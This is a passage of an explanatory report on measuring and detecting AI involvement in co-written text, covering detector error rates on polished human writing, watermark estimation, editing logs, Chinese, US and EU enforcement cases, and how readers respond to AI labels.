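In version 3 of the residents' article, a model drafts 600 words and the person rewrites a third of them. If the person replaces exactly 200 words, two thirds of the wording is the model's. If a model then paraphrases the person's 200 words and none of them survives, a word count would put the model's share at 100%. That would be a poor description of how the article was written, because the facts and the argument may still be the person's.

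*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) calls a mixed text heterogeneous if each passage has one identifiable author, and homogeneous if editing has combined both contributions within the same sentences. If a model replaces every word of a person's paragraph with a synonym, the paper still counts the result as mixed. Labelling each word of such a paragraph "human" or "AI" makes no sense.

Three measures are useful for comparing an earlier version of a text with a later one:

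- Retained words: the share of the later version's words that come unchanged from the earlier one.
- Edit distance: the smallest number of words that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, usually divided by the length of the longer version.
- Change of meaning: how far the two versions differ in what they tell the reader. Software estimates this by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then comparing the lists.

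The measures can disagree even about one sentence. Suppose that the person writes "The council may raise water charges next year", and a model makes one of two changes:

| Measure | "may" becomes "plans to" | "next year" moves to the front |
|---|---|---|
| Retained words | 7 of 9 (78%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Edit distance | 2 of 9 (22%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Change of meaning | Serious | None |

Edit distance rates the harmless change as more than twice as large as the one that makes the sentence false.

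Each measure suits a different legal threshold. Counting retained words suits a test of how much of the work AI produced, like the one in New York's bill. It could also help with the bill's copyright exemption, because it shows how much of a person's wording survives, although copyright can also protect a creative arrangement. Edit distance could help a provider recognise standard editing under the EU's AI Act, since correcting spelling usually changes few words. It would not work for translations, which change every word but need no mark. Change of meaning is closest to the EU's test for substantial alteration, but software that compares whole articles could easily miss one wrong verb among 600 words. None of these measures shows whether a person reviewed the text.

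All three also require the earlier version, which a model's provider has when the model produces its output. A reader or regulator normally doesn't have it and must rely on a detector. In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the degree of AI involvement is a property of the writing process and that a detector's score does not directly reveal it. They propose four classes instead of a score: human text, text with surface edits by AI, text that AI has reorganised while keeping the facts, and text that AI wrote from a topic or brief opening. These classes roughly fit versions 1 and 2 of the residents' article, but none covers a person who rewrites a model's draft, as in version 3.

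### Human writing that a model has polished

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested how detectors treat human writing that a model has polished. They took 300 human texts of six types, including speeches and research paper abstracts, all from before language models were in wide use. Five models polished each text to different degrees, set either by a description, from "extremely minor" to "major", or by a percentage of the words. After discarding versions whose meaning had drifted too far from the original, they ran the remaining texts, about 14,700, through twelve detectors.

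Most of the detectors wrongly flagged between 1% and 8% of the untouched human texts, but they flagged far more after slight polishing. When the Llama 2 7B model made extremely minor edits, the commercial detector ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the edited texts, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. Several detectors flagged barely more texts when the editing was heavier. One flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% with major polishing.

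Saha and Feizi count flags on lightly polished texts as false positives, which is reasonable if the question is whether a model wrote the text. But a software project that forbids any AI assistance, as Gentoo does, might consider the same flags correct.

The detectors in that study date from early 2025, but later research has found the same problem. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports a test on abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals, but flagged 64% and 38% of the abstracts, respectively, after AI had lightly refined them. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), GPT-4o, used as a detector, classified 99.2% of untouched Arabic articles correctly. Its accuracy fell to 87% when another model had polished the articles at a 25% setting.

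### Estimating the degree of editing

EditLens, a detector that Thai and colleagues built, estimates how much AI has edited a text, not only whether AI was involved. The researchers had models edit human texts according to instructions such as "Fix any mistakes" and measured how much each result differed from the original. They then trained a model to predict that difference from the edited text alone, as a score between 0 and 1.

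EditLens correctly sorted 90.2% of test texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero and 73.0% for an existing Pangram detector. Three of the four researchers worked for Pangram Labs, so they had a commercial interest in the result. The team also had to decide how small an edit had to be to count as none, and set that limit after inspecting examples. Lawmakers face much the same decision when they define minor editing.

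The team also tried nine standard commands in the writing assistant Grammarly. EditLens rated "Fix any mistakes" the mildest, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" the most invasive. The European Commission's guidelines similarly exempt grammar corrections and require a mark on summaries.

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, put a smaller version of EditLens through a harder test. Three models edited human texts in many different ways, and the researchers analysed 273,420 edited versions of 980 originals. The right answer was therefore always "edited":

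| Type of editing | Called human | Called edited | Called AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 5.2% | 67.8% | 27.0% |
| Grammar | 41.7% | 57.3% | 1.1% |
| Tone and style | 4.4% | 67.2% | 28.4% |
| Structure | 3.5% | 61.9% | 34.6% |

Version 1 of the residents' article, with its corrected grammar, is therefore unlikely to be mistaken for a model's work. Version 2, in which a model rewrites the style and structure, might well be, even though all the information is the person's. The result also depended on the editing model. EditLens classified 40.4% of the texts edited by a Llama model as AI-generated, but only 11.5% of those edited by GPT-OSS. Two writers who asked for the same help could therefore get different results because they used different models.

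A single score also doesn't show what kind of editing took place. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calculates the overall amount of AI editing by multiplying its scope, the proportion of words that AI has affected, by its intensity, the average size of the change to those words. If a model slightly changes 360 of the article's 600 words (scope 0.6, intensity 0.2), the total is 0.12, the same as if it drastically rewrites only 90 words (scope 0.15, intensity 0.8). A law that limited the total would treat these cases alike, even though the light changes might be harmless polishing and the rewritten passage might contain a new and false claim.

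These tools are less reliable when a person edits a model's draft, as in version 3. In a collection of AI texts that human experts had revised, EditLens gave the revised version a lower AI score in 88.9% of cases. MixDetect lowered its estimate of AI editing in only 66.5% or 70.4% of cases, depending on how Bao and colleagues had trained it. They warn against using MixDetect as the only basis for serious decisions about individuals.

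A text can become harder to classify as AI edits more of it. In *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark*, Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models edit 15,722 human documents in stages until AI had rewritten every sentence, and kept nine versions of each, from 0% to 100% AI-edited. The versions in the middle were often harder to classify than those at either end.

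In one of the tests, a Gemini model had to pick out the AI-edited sentences in student essays. Its score, which combines the share of edited sentences it found with the share of its picks that were right, was 71.5 out of 100 when AI had edited 40% of the sentences. The score fell to 53.6 at the next stage, when AI had edited half of them. The drop was partly due to the type of editing. At that stage the models were shortening sentences, and in separate tests that held the amount of editing constant, shortened sentences were generally harder to detect than expanded ones.

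Newer general-purpose models can also act as detectors. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that they almost never classified human writing as AI text. The study puts any human text that has passed through a model, however lightly edited, in a separate category for human ideas in AI prose. In the lightest versions from Bsharat and colleagues' collection, the median edit changed only 2% of the words. Pangram's version 4.1 labels a text AI-assisted only above a certain level of editing. Two detectors could therefore disagree about version 1 of the residents' article and both be right by their own definitions.

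### How often a flagged text is human

A low error rate does not guarantee that most flags are right, because that also depends on how common AI text is. Suppose an editor checks 10,000 articles, of which 1,000 are AI-generated and 9,000 are written entirely by people. The detector catches 90% of the AI articles, which is 900, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the human ones, which is 45. About 5% of the 945 flagged articles are therefore human.

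In general, if *p* is the proportion of AI texts, *d* the proportion of those that the detector catches and *f* the proportion of human texts that it wrongly flags, the human share of all flagged texts is:

(1 − *p*) × *f* ÷ [(1 − *p*) × *f* + *p* × *d*]

The next table keeps *d* at 90% and varies the other two numbers:

| Human texts wrongly flagged | Human share of flags if 10% of texts are AI-generated | Human share of flags if 1% are AI-generated |
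|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 28% | 81% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 35% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

The three error rates come from research on actual detectors. The Decoder reported that in a test by the research group Epoch AI, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 of 495 human passages, or 3.8%, while Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) propose that institutions set a maximum error rate before they choose a detector. Only Pangram met their strict limit of 0.5% without losing accuracy. The lowest rate comes from *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), in which Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, or 0.02%. Because this estimate is based on a single error, the true rate could be as high as 0.11%.

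Some free detectors are far worse. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of Jabarian and Imas's work from the University of Chicago's BFI, reports that open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text.

The assumption that a detector catches 90% of AI texts may be too high. The study of abstracts found that Pangram's miss rate depended heavily on which model had rewritten the text, and reached four in five for one model. At that rate, the editor's detector would catch only 200 of the 1,000 AI articles. If it still wrongly flagged 45 human ones, 18% of the flagged articles would be human-written.

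Including mixed work changes the calculation much more. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 articles are AI-generated, 2,000 were written by people and lightly polished by a model, and 7,000 were untouched by any model. The detector again flags 900 of the AI-generated articles and about one of the untouched ones. If it also flags 64% of the polished articles, the rate at which Pangram flagged refined abstracts, that adds 1,280. About 59% of all flagged articles would then be human writing with light AI editing. At GPTZero's rate of 38%, the share would be 46%.

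Those 1,280 flags would be correct if the editor were applying a ban on all AI assistance, but mostly wrong if the rule exempted light editing.

Some detectors offer a "mixed" label for such cases, but it is less reliable than their "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely labelled them "AI", but their error rates rose when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels as evidence of AI use. The increase was large for Pangram.

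### The Workado case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has acted against one company, Workado, for overstating how well its AI Content Detector worked. Workado advertised that the detector could tell human from AI text with 98% accuracy. In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC alleged that the company had no reliable evidence for this figure. According to the complaint, the model behind the detector was trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing material. In testing, the detector correctly classified only about 53% of non-academic AI text.

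Workado settled the case, and the commissioners approved the final order 3–0, according to the FTC. The law firm FKKS dates the approval to 28 August 2025. Workado may no longer make claims about a detector's effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. It must keep that evidence, describe it on its website and email eligible customers about the settlement. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions.

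The order covers tools for detecting text, images or video that AI has generated "or altered", so it would also apply to claims about mixed work. It sets no minimum accuracy, so Workado could lawfully sell a poor detector if it described the results honestly.

Even if the claim of 98% accuracy had been true, it would have given customers little idea how far to trust a flag. If a detector classified 98% of AI texts and 98% of human texts correctly, and one text in ten were AI-generated, about 16% of flagged texts would still be human. The figure also doesn't cover lightly edited writing, where accuracy can't be measured until somebody decides how such writing should be classified.

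### What editing does to watermarks and metadata

A provider's hidden mark can be better evidence than a detector's estimate, because the provider adds it deliberately. A text watermark uses a secret key to slightly influence which words the model chooses. Anyone with the key can then test whether the words follow the expected pattern more often than chance would explain.

Detecting a watermark is easier than calculating how much of the text carries it. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts*, proved that one widely used method cannot reveal the share at all without further information. This method secretly divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and makes the model favour green ones. Suppose that half the words in ordinary human writing are green, and that 60% are green in the text under examination. Several explanations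 fit equally well:

- A fifth of the text comes from a model that chose only green words.
- Half of it comes from a model that chose green words 70% of the time.
- All of it comes from a model that chose green words 60% of the time.

The strength of the model's preference varies with the text and the prompt, so the person checking cannot tell which explanation is right.

Other watermarks give a more detailed signal for each word, and Li and colleagues developed accurate ways to estimate the model's share of a text for several of them. These work best when edits are spread fairly evenly, so they would work less well if the person had rewritten only one section of the residents' article. Each signal also depends on a word and some of the words before it, so changing one word can disturb several signals. In version 3, an estimate based on the surviving signals could therefore put the model's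 share of the wording below two thirds.

A watermark can also exaggerate the model's contribution, because at best it measures how much of the wording the model produced. If a model that adds watermarks rewrites a person's whole article, as in version 2, the mark may run through the entire text even though the facts and argument are the person's.

Metadata has a different weakness because it is attached to the file, not the words. It can disappear all at once when text moves between programs, although editing the words does not gradually weaken it. If a person rewrites every sentence in a file that a model created, the file may still record an AI origin. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote a text, and one that survives says little about how much a model contributed.

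### What an editing log can show

An editing log records how a document changed over time. Many word processors save earlier versions, and some tools also record when someone typed or pasted text. Unlike a detector, a log lets people compare the final text with an earlier version. If the log for version 3 contained the model's draft and the published article, anyone could count the 400 words that were kept.

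The log may not show where the words came from. A block of 600 words that appears at once might be a model's draft, a colleague's text or the writer's own work from another document. Typed words may not be the writer's own either. The model provider's record of the prompts and outputs could fill some of these gaps. But the provider and the writer hold separate records, and both may have good reasons to keep them private. A reporter's drafts, for example, might identify a confidential source.

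Logs are most useful to people who want to show that they did the work. A missing log proves little, since a writer may have worked on paper or used a program that saves no history. The outcome of a dispute may therefore depend on which side has to prove authorship.

For the EU's review exemption, a log shows the order of events better than the quality of a review. It could distinguish version 3 of the residents' article from version 5, if it recorded when the person signed off the text and when a model rewrote it. But if the person phoned the water company, confirmed every figure and found nothing to correct, the log would show no changes, just as if nobody had checked anything. The group would need a separate note of who checked which facts, and when.

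## What enforcement has shown so far

If a platform accuses a writer of hiding a model's help, the writer may need drafts or an editing log to respond, and many people keep neither. The Beijing Internet Court addressed this problem in *Tang v. a technology company*, a dispute over a short post that a platform had taken for unlabelled AI text. Chinese regulators have also penalised tens of thousands of accounts, mostly for invented news, impersonation and other plain deception, where it hardly mattered how much of the wording came from a model.

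### Tang's post about driving lessons

The court published the case on 10 September 2025 in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of eight "typical cases" on AI. Typical cases guide Chinese judges and the public but do not bind later courts. National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which translates the collection, adds that cases like Tang's may have limited authority because the Supreme People's Court has not endorsed them.

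Tang's post was a little over 200 Chinese characters long, or fewer than 200 words in English. In it, Tang told readers that a job would not earn them much but could give them a new outlook, and advised anyone who wanted to drive to take lessons during a quiet holiday, before work filled their time. The platform decided that the post contained unlabelled AI-generated content. It hid the post and barred Tang from posting for a day.

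Tang appealed to the platform without success, then sued for breach of contract and denied using AI at all. The dispute arose before China's labelling measures took effect, so the court looked to the platform's agreement with its users.

The court sided with the platform on most points of principle. It said that people who create content with AI tools should label it honestly, and the platform had published a notice requiring this. The notice was part of the user agreement, so the platform was entitled to check posts and act against those that broke the rule. The court also did not object to the platform using an algorithm to do this.

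The platform lost because its evidence was insufficient. The court held that a user should normally offer some initial proof of human authorship, such as drafts, original files or source data. But Tang had composed the post on the spot and had nothing to produce, so asking for such proof would have been unreasonable. Because the platform controlled the algorithm and judged its results, the court expected the platform to justify or explain its conclusion.

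The platform could do neither. It submitted the algorithm's official registration details, but the court could not establish that they were related to the decision about Tang. Its staff had also reviewed the post by hand, looking for very obvious signs of human emotion. The court found this standard unscientific and unconvincing. Advice about driving lessons gives a writer little reason to show emotion, and a model can produce emotional text on request.

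The court ordered the platform to make the post visible again and delete its records of the violation. The platform appealed but withdrew the appeal, so the judgment stands.

The court found that the platform had punished Tang without a factual basis, but did not find that Tang had written the post. This seems sensible, given that nobody could establish the truth. But it leaves platforms unsure how much they have to explain, because the court called for a "moderate" explanation in its summary without describing one that would have been enough. A platform might have to reveal the score its detector gave the post, the score at which it acts, and how often the detector is wrong about texts that short.

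Because of Tang's denial, the court also did not have to decide how much AI help was too much. The platform's rule covered any post "containing" AI-generated content, so it could have applied to a post in which a model had lightly edited two sentences.

The court's approach to evidence would work differently for mixed work. The residents' group would probably have drafts of its 600-word article, and a court could expect to see them. In version 1, the drafts would help the group by showing that the model had only corrected the grammar. In version 2, they would show that the facts and argument were the residents' own, but also that a model had rewritten the text, so the group's careful records could be the best evidence against it.

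### Fake recommendations in Hangzhou

Another Chinese case concerned a tool that mass-produced false recommendations. According to the Hangzhou government's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case*, two companies offered the tool as a website, an app and a mini program inside the messaging service WeChat. Users entered details such as a product's name and brand, and with one click received several hundred words that read like a customer's own experience. The tool imitated the style of a well-known social media platform, used names associated with the platform and encouraged users to publish the results there.

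The platform, whose rules require users to share real experiences, sued for copyright infringement and unfair competition. LeiTech's *AI-generated fake endorsements are highly deceptive!* reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled in the platform's favour and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the decision. The two companies had to stop and pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,700). The court held that the law protects the platform's commercial interest in authentic content. It found that the companies had failed to take reasonable care in how they ran the tool and in the purpose it served.

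A label would not have fixed the problem, because a review of a meal nobody ate is false either way. Liu Dingding, an internet industry analyst quoted by the Hangzhou government, sees nothing wrong with using AI to help write promotional text and objects only to invented experiences. LeiTech found similar views among Chinese internet users, some of whom would accept AI-polished reviews from people who had actually visited the restaurant.

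This distinction is reasonable, but a writing tool can't easily apply it. An honest diner and a paid fraudster might enter the same restaurant's name and ask for the same 300-word review. The court did not need to tell them apart, because the companies had built and promoted the tool for posts that required no experience of the product. A general chatbot that writes a review on request would be a harder case, since its provider has not aimed it at one platform or at fake reviews.

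### Chinese campaigns against unlabelled content

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a set of labelling cases on 12 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*, 2026). Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, describes this as the first major enforcement action the regulator had disclosed since labels became compulsory. The action covered Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and WeChat.

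China's crackdown on unlabelled AI-generated content led to penalties for 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). The violations included made-up stories, impersonation of public figures and malicious reports of incidents that never happened. These would mislead people whether a model had produced the whole post or half of it.

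In April the regulator then acted against companies that supply AI tools, including those behind the apps CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, for failing to label AI-generated content (TechNode, *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content*, 2026). Officials questioned and warned the companies, ordered them to correct the failures and penalised the individuals responsible (Xinhua, *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations*, 2026).

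CapCut is a video editor, so many of its users presumably combine their own footage with AI effects. China's measures have no exemption for light changes, and a case about such a video could have shown how much editing requires a label. But Xinhua's report does not identify which outputs lacked labels.

The regulator began a broader four-month campaign on 30 April. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists its targets, including disinformation, violations of minors' rights, distorted versions of classic literature and low-grade AI material called "digital swill". *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026), from the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, gives results for both phases. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) has comparable figures for the first phase of the previous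 year's campaign.

| Action | Accounts penalised | Items removed | AI products, websites or apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 campaign, first phase | Over 3,700 | Over 960,000 | Over 3,500 |
| Unlabelled content, February 2026 | 13,421 | Over 543,000 | Not given |
| 2026 campaign, first phase | Over 26,000 | Over 6 million | Over 14,000 |
| 2026 campaign, second phase, to 2 September | Over 49,000 | Over 5.61 million | Over 2,400 |

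Only the February figures are specifically about missing labels. The campaigns also covered material that would be illegal even with a label, such as content harmful to children. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives a much higher number for missing labels, but a machine wrote the summary, so it is weaker evidence than the regulator's count.

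The first phase removed about six times as many items in 2026 as in 2025. There was also far more AI content to find, so the increase does not necessarily mean that regulators had become stricter. Xinhua reported in April that more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips were produced in China in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before.

### Mixed material in deception cases

Some Chinese deception cases involved material that combined human and AI work. In one of the Beijing Internet Court's eight cases, a video advertising books on family education combined real footage of a well-known education expert's lectures with an AI copy of the expert's voice. The court did not have to measure the AI share, because the expert had never agreed to promote the books. It held the bookseller jointly liable with the influencer who had posted the video, since the bookseller could have checked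 it. *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content* (Jiang, 2025) reports that, by November 2025, platforms had punished more than 11,000 accounts for impersonating public figures.

Another case in the Beijing collection did depend on how much a person had contributed, but it was about copyright. The plaintiff, Li, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman at dusk, choosing the model, the prompts and the settings. Liu published the picture without permission and cut off Li's signature. The court held that Li's choices made the picture an original work and Li its author. The US Copyright Office, by contrast, does not accept prompts alone as authorship. China's labelling measures have no exemption for human authors, so a person in Li's position could own the copyright in a picture and still have to declare it as AI-generated.

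People who publish a model's output are also responsible for it. MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case* (2026) reports that someone who had spread a defamatory AI-generated video about a livestreaming company cited the video's AI origin as a defence. The court held that users must verify what they publish and ordered a public apology.

### The cost of a wrong flag

The platform banned Tang from posting for a day and hid one of Tang's posts. Tang had to sue to get the post back, while the platform only had to reverse what it had done. Tang had not asked for compensation, and the order included none. Few people would sue over a one-day ban, so a platform will rarely have to defend such a decision.

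Chinese regulators press platforms to find unlabelled content, and in February they ordered them to step up inspections. By September, Douyin, Weibo and other large platforms had strengthened their detection systems, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Platforms have a reason to flag too much, because missing an unlabelled post may get them into trouble with the regulator, while wrongly flagging a post usually only annoys a user.

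The published totals don't show how many mistakes were made. If only 1% of the February removals were wrong, more than 5,000 items were wrongly removed. People who write straight into a comment box are the least able to prove a mistake, although the Tang ruling helps those who sue. Writers who had a model polish their text are in an even weaker position, because detectors flag polished human writing far more often than untouched writing, and they can't truthfully say, as Tang did, that they used no AI.

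A platform could reduce the harm by labelling a post provisionally while it considers an appeal, and hiding the post only if the appeal fails. The notice in Tang's case provided for labels and limits on a post's circulation. A mistaken label can damage a writer's reputation, but people can still read the post and judge it for themselves.

Private individuals also falsely claim that something is AI-generated, and in China they can face penalties for it. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes 14 cases that police publicised in August. In one, a man in Yangzhou falsely claimed that a company's official video of a drifting car was AI-generated. He had also invented a story about a self-driving vehicle hitting a sanitation worker. Most people in the 14 cases received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges.

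### Why US bot laws are hard to enforce

The US bot and chatbot laws are hard to enforce because they protect people who do not realise they are dealing with software, and so have no reason to complain. An enforcer who does hear of a hidden bot still has to prove what the particular statute requires.

California's 2018 law requires the most proof. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) notes that the required intent may often be hard to prove. The furniture shop with a bot called Emma could say it chose the name because it sounded friendly. The statute also sets no penalty, so an enforcer needs another law to obtain one.

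Maine's law is much easier to apply, because nobody has to prove that a consumer was misled or harmed. But when a service combines staff and software, it is hard to find out what happened. The company's logs may show which replies a person read before sending, but a customer can't see them. New Jersey requires a notice at the start of the interaction, which is simple to check. However, its law covers only the sale or advertising of merchandise and real estate.

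In Utah, an investigator can test an ordinary shop's chatbot by asking whether it is human, but a customer who never asked has no grounds for complaint under the state's disclosure rule.

An advertiser violates New York's law on synthetic performers only if it actually knew that the performer was synthetic, though the law does not require proof that the advertisement misled anyone about the product. A business that bought a finished advertisement from an agency could say it thought the customer on screen was a real actor. Disproving this might require the agency's emails and production files. The penalty for a first violation is $1,000, so the investigation could easily cost more than it brings in.

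Enforcers can often use general consumer law instead of the bot laws. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a business may have to disclose a chatbot if customers would not expect one and knowing about it would probably affect what they buy or do. State laws against deceptive business practices work similarly, and DLA Piper expects that state attorneys general may apply them to advertising that involves AI. The Federal Trade Commission relied on its general powers when it acted against Workado over the company's AI detector. Counting only cases under the bot laws would therefore understate how far regulators can act against undisclosed bots.

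General consumer law does not fit services that combine human and machine work especially well. If a model drafts a message about a delivery date and an employee approves it, few customers would change their plans on learning about the model. A consumer-law claim would be stronger if the message contained financial advice and the employee had approved it unread, because customers may well choose an adviser expecting human judgement.

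### Who enforces Article 50

In the EU, national market surveillance authorities share enforcement of Article 50 with the European Commission's AI Office. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. Amendments that the European Union adopted in 2026 make the AI Office solely responsible, with some exceptions, for two kinds of system:

- systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group
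- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine

The AI Office would therefore check whether Anthropic marks text from Claude. If a newspaper used Claude to draft articles, a national authority would check the newspaper's labels. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if it is the system's provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. A national authority would also supervise the residents' group.

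Authorities can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. A national authority that suspects a company supervised by the AI Office can ask the Office to assess the matter. The Office then has four months to say whether it will use its powers.

The AI Office can demand information, enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to explain its AI system. It can also order a company to preserve data, which could matter in a dispute about mixed work if the provider still holds the prompts and outputs. The Office must set out its preliminary findings before it rules against a company, and the company can offer binding commitments to end the case.

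Authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and EU institutions up to €750,000. If a company resists an investigation or ignores a decision, the AI Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. The office has five years to penalise a violation, and it must publish its decisions with the companies' names.

A company that signs the code of practice can still be fined, but the European Commission lets authorities count measures taken under the code as a reason to reduce the fine. A signatory that opts out of part of the code loses this benefit for that part. Companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with those in the code and explain the differences.

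News searches in early December 2026 turned up no investigation into labelling or marking under Article 50. The duties were four months old, and the marking duty had just begun for older generative systems. Poland's AI enforcement office started work on 28 October, almost three months after the rules took effect, according to *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效,未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The office can inspect companies, order them to correct violations or stop using a system, and impose fines. The same report says common EU technical standards for marking are still in preparation, which may make authorities reluctant to punish a provider for an imperfect mark.

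A case about mixed text would probably depend on proof of human review. Suppose a reader runs the residents' article through a detector and complains that it has no label. The detector's result could not settle the complaint, because version 3 is lawful without a label even though a model drafted it. The authority would have to ask the group for its record of who checked the facts and when.

This resembles the Beijing court's approach, since the party best placed to have the evidence must produce it. A volunteer who checked every figure by telephone and kept no notes would be in much the same position as Tang, whom the court excused from producing records that could not exist. But an EU authority might be less forgiving, because the volunteer's group could have written down whom it called.

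## How readers take a label on co-written work

The residents' group could avoid a dispute over its fact-checking records by labelling its article voluntarily. But experiments suggest that a plain "AI-generated" label makes readers assume a model did nearly everything, which is wrong for most mixed work. Readers also believe labelled text slightly less, and they trust people who admit to using AI less. More specific wording can correct this assumption, but it does not reliably restore trust.

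### What readers think the model did

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two online experiments with 4,976 participants in total. In the first, run in 2023, 1,976 Americans each rated 16 headlines, half of them true. People wrote some of the headlines and ChatGPT wrote the others. An AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, while the label "False" lowered them by 9.33. The AI label had a similar effect whether the headlines were true or false, and whether people or ChatGPT wrote them.

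The second experiment, in March 2024, tested why. About 3,000 people in the US and UK rated ten headlines, and some of them first read an explanation of what "AI-generated" meant:

| Explanation of the label | Change in ratings on a 6-point scale | Closest version of the residents' article |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | – |
| A journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style | No significant change | 2 |
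| AI wrote a first draft from a journalist's sources | No significant change | 3 or 4 |
| AI chose the topic and wrote everything | −0.08 | None |

Readers who saw the label without an explanation reacted much like those told that AI had done everything. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people take the bare label to mean full automation, though none of the residents' five versions was fully automated.

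The explanation about a first draft left out whether anyone had checked the draft, yet readers still did not rate the headline lower. So they might be as lenient towards version 4, which a person only skimmed, as towards version 3, where a person checked every fact.

### Belief and persuasion

Later research has found only small effects on belief. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) surveyed a random sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024 for *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*. Everyone read an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC news page, and half saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range, and interest in the policy by 3.2%. It did not significantly change support for the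 policy or concern about misinformation.

Half the participants had first read a short introduction to generative AI. Judging by the published figures, the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points among them and 0.24 among the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest that the introduction made AI seem more normal. If so, the label's effect may be smaller now than in 2024, when about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about the technology.

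Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not significantly reduce its persuasiveness (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*). In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers attributed the message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or left it unattributed.

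On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. With the AI label, the gain was 0.11 points larger than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points smaller than with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate participants judged the messages to be or how willing they were to share them. Older participants, however, reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

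The word "expert" may have offset some distrust, and the team deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views. Still, both studies suggest that a label has little effect on how much a text persuades its readers. Voters would learn from a label on a misleading political leaflet that AI had helped to write it, but the label would probably not protect them much from the leaflet's argument.

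### Trust in the person who discloses

The penalty seems larger when people judge the user of AI instead of the text. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona reported 13 experiments in which participants consistently placed less trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, the university's summary of the work, puts the total at more than 5,000 participants and gives three examples:

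- Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after a disclosure.

Trust fell even when people were told that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed the output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. People with a favourable view of technology lost trust too, though less of it.

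The proofreading result seems to contradict Altay and Gilardi, who found no significant penalty when readers learned that AI had only improved an article's style. The results probably differ because the two teams asked different questions. Proofreading gives readers little reason to doubt a fact, but it may affect what they think of the writer. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure made people seem less authentic and less committed to the job, and their way of working less typical. Voters might believe every figure in a councillor's speech and still think less of the councillor for letting a model write it.

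In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use than when the user admitted it.

### Labels that describe the model's part

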